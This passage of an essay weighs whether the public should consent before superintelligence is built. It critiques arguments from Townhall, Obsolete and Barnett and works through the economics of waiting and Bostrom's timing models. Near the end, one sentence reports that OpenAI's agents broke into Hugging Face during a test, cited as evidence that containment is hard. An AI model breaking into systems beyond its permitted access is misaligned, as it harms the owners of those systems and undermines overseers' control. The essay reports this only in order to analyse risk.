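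He makes a good point about personal preferences. Someone might oppose superintelligence in the abstract but accept some risk for a drug that would save her daughter. But a well-run panel could ask about both and let her think through the conflict. The comparison with vaccines is less convincing. Scientists can establish how often a vaccine causes a serious reaction, but legislators decide whether it should be compulsory. Laypeople in Cambridge, Massachusetts, needed only about four months to reach a sensible recommendation on recombinant DNA, though that was a narrower subject.

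Greenblatt was testing whether the considered views of ordinary people would matter to Barnett, and he found that they would matter little. A hundred English speakers couldn't authorize anything for the whole world, and Greenblatt didn't claim that they could.

In the title of a February 2025 post, Barnett claims that the standard case for delaying AI "appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions". The demand for consent certainly rests on such assumptions. A surgeon may not operate on a man who refuses, even when sure that the operation would add ten years to his life, and most people who accept that rule don't regard it as a mistake about costs and benefits.

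### Mud huts and faster horses

In late 2026 the conservative news site Townhall (2026) asked whether technological innovation should be up for a vote. It was responding to Dario Amodei's CBS interview of the previous year, which it wrongly presented as new. The article quotes a post by a user of the social network X who wrote that if people could vote on every advance, "we'd still be living in mud huts". The article itself makes a similar argument:

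1. Most people fear change and can't imagine what a new technology will bring.
2. So if people could vote on every new technology, they would reject most of them.
3. A society that rejects most new technologies stays poor.
4. So people shouldn't vote on new technologies.

The argument would be fairly persuasive if anyone wanted a vote on every new technology. A national referendum on the zip or the dishwasher would have wasted everyone's time, because people who disliked them could simply not buy them. The demand for prior consent covers only changes that people can't later undo. And where publics have voted on nuclear power or genetic engineering, they have said yes as well as no. (The mud huts are an odd example in any case, since people built some of the earliest mud-brick villages as they were taking up farming, without a vote.)

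Mistaken refusals can still do harm. If voters in 1800 had banned vaccination out of fear, many children would have died. But those voters could have lifted the ban after seeing children in a neighbouring country survive, whereas people who wrongly approved something fatal to everyone couldn't correct their mistake.

Townhall also says that the market is a form of democracy, because customers reward useful products and companies that take bad risks lose money. This works well for a bad restaurant, but poorly when most of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and not at all if a failure kills all the customers. Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for Daily Maverick, says that normally companies make products, customers decide whether they are worth the price, and governments step in to stop measurable harms such as poisons and child labour. He thinks this arrangement breaks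 down for AI partly because nobody can trace how a system has shifted millions of people's opinions. He wants a vote but admits he has no idea what question to put on the ballot.

The article says that voters should still choose who holds power and set the limits on it, because those decisions most need people's consent. A superintelligence that could defeat any army or replace most workers would clearly affect who holds power, unlike an improved dishwasher, so by this standard it is a matter for voters.

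Opponents and supporters of a vote are both confident about the result. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, claims that no public would choose to build machines designed to replace its labour, and argues that "any legitimate democratic process would start with deciding whether to build it". The Townhall article also predicts that the public would vote no, out of fear, and treats that as a reason not to ask. Barnett expects an informed panel to let AI go ahead, but doesn't think the panel's answer would matter much. These predictions can't all be right, and the simplest way to settle the disagreement would be to ask the public.

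### Whether using AI is consenting to it

1. Hundreds of millions of people willingly use AI systems.
2. People who willingly use a technology consent to it.
3. So the public has consented to what AI companies are doing.

Samuel replies that use counts as consent only if it is informed and free of pressure. She notes that she would leave X if journalists didn't need it for their work. She adds that someone who asks a chatbot for a shopping list may be consenting to that chatbot, but not to the companies' larger project of building general AI.

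A better version of the argument would point to paying subscribers. AI companies say openly that they want to build far more powerful systems, so an informed subscriber knows that her money helps pay for them. She arguably shares some responsibility for the project. But she can't consent for her neighbours, just as passengers whose tickets help pay for an airport's new runway can't agree to the noise on behalf of the people who live under the flight path.

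Kane (2026) writes in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* that the industry pushes people to adopt AI out of fear of being left behind, and looks to medical and social research for a better model of consent. A volunteer in a drug trial can normally leave at any time without losing her ordinary care. Someone who gives up chatbots can't leave in the same way, because she still has to look for work in an economy that AI is changing.

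AI companies do sometimes ask people what they want. The newsletter Obsolete describes how Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude. Obsolete dismisses this as market research because the company decides what to do with the answers. That seems a little harsh, since the participants may well have improved the principles. But nobody asked them whether to build something far more powerful than Claude.

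### Whether the record is a warning

Supporters of prior consent sometimes treat its absence in the past as a reason to insist on it now. They say that in one transition after another, the people harmed by a change had no say in it until it was irreversible.

The historical record only partly supports the demand for prior consent. The five cases are famous because they were enormous and hard to reverse, so they aren't a fair sample of technologies that nobody voted on. No public approved anaesthetics or the bicycle in advance either, and hardly anyone regrets them. Asking the public also might not always have helped. A British electorate that included workers might have treated the weavers better, but Swiss voters rejected higher charges on fuel in 2021 even though they knew a great deal about climate change.

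The five cases do show that people have to live with a mistake about an irreversible change for a very long time. That alone doesn't justify waiting, because waiting has disadvantages too, and people may learn nothing from it. Economists have studied when waiting is worthwhile.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness area when nobody yet knows how much people will later value it. People who leave it alone can still develop it if they learn that it is worth little, but people who develop it can't get it back if they learn that it was precious. Waiting therefore has extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain,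 the step is irreversible and people can learn something while they wait.

A small example shows why all three conditions matter. In Daily Maverick, Sidley quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris as saying that the heads of top AI companies privately expect an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance of extinction. That is hearsay, but the odds will do for an illustration. Suppose that building a new technology yields a benefit of 100 with probability 0.8 and a loss of 500 otherwise. Building it now is worth

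0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20

Now suppose that waiting costs 10 and reveals whether the technology would succeed. People would then build it only if it would, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70

If people could undo a failure and lose only 20, building now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20, or 76, which is more than the 70 they would get by waiting. They should then build now and fix the problem if it arises. If failure is permanent but waiting reveals nothing, people will still have no good reason to build afterwards, so they lose 10 by waiting.

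| Choice | Failure is permanent | People can undo failure at a loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | −20 | 76 |
| Wait, learn the answer, then decide | 70 | 70 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then decide | −10 | 66 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

The general rule is simple. Waiting for a clear answer prevents a loss L that would happen with probability p, and it costs c, so it is better than building now if

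p × L > c

If failure means a permanent loss of 500 and waiting means a loss of 10, people should wait unless the chance of failure is below 2%. If they could undo the failure at a loss of 20, they should wait only if that chance is above 50%.

Real tests rarely give a clear answer. Suppose a safety test passes every good system but catches only half of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth 80 − 0.1 × 500 − 10, or 20, which is still better than building now or never building. If the test caught fewer than 30% of bad systems, people would do better to give up on the technology immediately than to wait for the test. The case for waiting therefore depends on researchers learning whether a superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it, and nobody knows yet whether they would.

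In business, waiting can be very valuable even when no lives are at stake. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) simulated an irreversible investment whose costs and benefits change unpredictably. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, a company should wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

The history of fossil fuels fits the model fairly well. In 1965 nobody knew how harmful the warming would be, but within 30 years scientists knew much more. Governments that had built fewer coal plants in the meantime would have had more freedom to use that knowledge. Their people would also have had less electricity, a real loss, especially in poor countries. The model doesn't fit early farming at all, because people who planted a little more each year weren't learning anything about what billions of descendants would need.

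This calculation doesn't require a vote, so a dictator could use it too. But it shows that taking time to ask the public can be worthwhile, because researchers can use the same time to learn. It also assumes that failure would be five times as bad as success would be good. Whoever chooses that number largely decides the answer, and different people would choose very different ones.

### Who pays for delay

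Waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to it. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, a pause would be irreversible for a woman who died of cancer before it ended, so she has as much reason to complain about it as a healthy man has to complain about a reckless launch.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this objection in detail. He thinks that building superintelligence resembles risky surgery for a fatal condition more than Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day anyway. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, it keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance x of failure satisfies

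(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x below about 97%. The 97% is only a break-even point for average life expectancy when the alternative is never to launch. With a gain of 20 years instead of 1,360, it falls to 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. In his basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the death rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this comes to about 19%. Beyond that point, another year of research would prevent fewer expected deaths than would occur in the meantime. If the risk started at 20%, people would wait about eight months, and if it started at 10%, they would launch immediately. If research halved the risk every year, they would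 wait until it was about 3%.

The result depends heavily on one of his simplifications. He assumes a constant death rate and an average of 40 years left to live, so one person in 40 dies each year in the model. But 170,000 deaths a day among 8.2 billion people is only about one in 130 a year, since most people aren't old. Using that rate in the same formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6%, and people facing a 10% risk would wait nearly five years instead of launching at once. This correction works only for fairly short waits, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

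Bostrom also considers people who value the near future more than the distant future, or who would rather keep the years they have than risk them for many more. These preferences usually make the optimal delay longer, but not very long. In many versions of the model, the best course is to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers can learn most by studying the real system.

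Nick Bostrom's calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* count only people alive today. In a preface to the online version, he says that anyone seeking the best timing overall would have to consider other important factors too. He argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. A trustee for the unborn would therefore probably ask for more time than his 2026 models allow.

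Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish people who mainly want to survive should accept even more risk. This is a reason not to leave the decision to a few executives, who might reasonably want to gamble for their own sake when the people they put at risk would not.

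People also differ in how much they would gain from speed. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, and he argues that policy should perhaps give their interests extra weight. But not everyone who might benefit wants to hurry. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI could kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom allows for such disagreements, since people disagree about the risk and may care about their grandchildren as well as themselves.

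If superintelligence is like surgery, somebody has to ask for the patient's consent. But billions of people would undergo this operation at once, and some of them would refuse it. Since they can't each have their own way, the closest equivalent to a patient's consent is a decision by bodies entitled to decide for them. Those bodies would have to hear from people with cancer as well as from healthy people.

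Bostrom also warns that during a pause, developers might move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes, an enforcement agency might become oppressive, and the pause might quietly become permanent. A public deciding whether to wait should know about these serious risks. An expiry date would make a permanent pause less likely, but it would do nothing about secret programmes.

The pause that Bostrom favours would be a natural time to ask the public, since people would know much more about the system by then. But the pause would come after somebody had built the system, so it would be safe only if the system stayed contained. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any public release, and a superintelligence might be much harder to contain. The public would therefore have to decide earlier, with less information, whether to let anyone build one.

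A demand for prior consent doesn't have to mean a long delay, because voters who found Bostrom's argument convincing could tell the companies to go faster.
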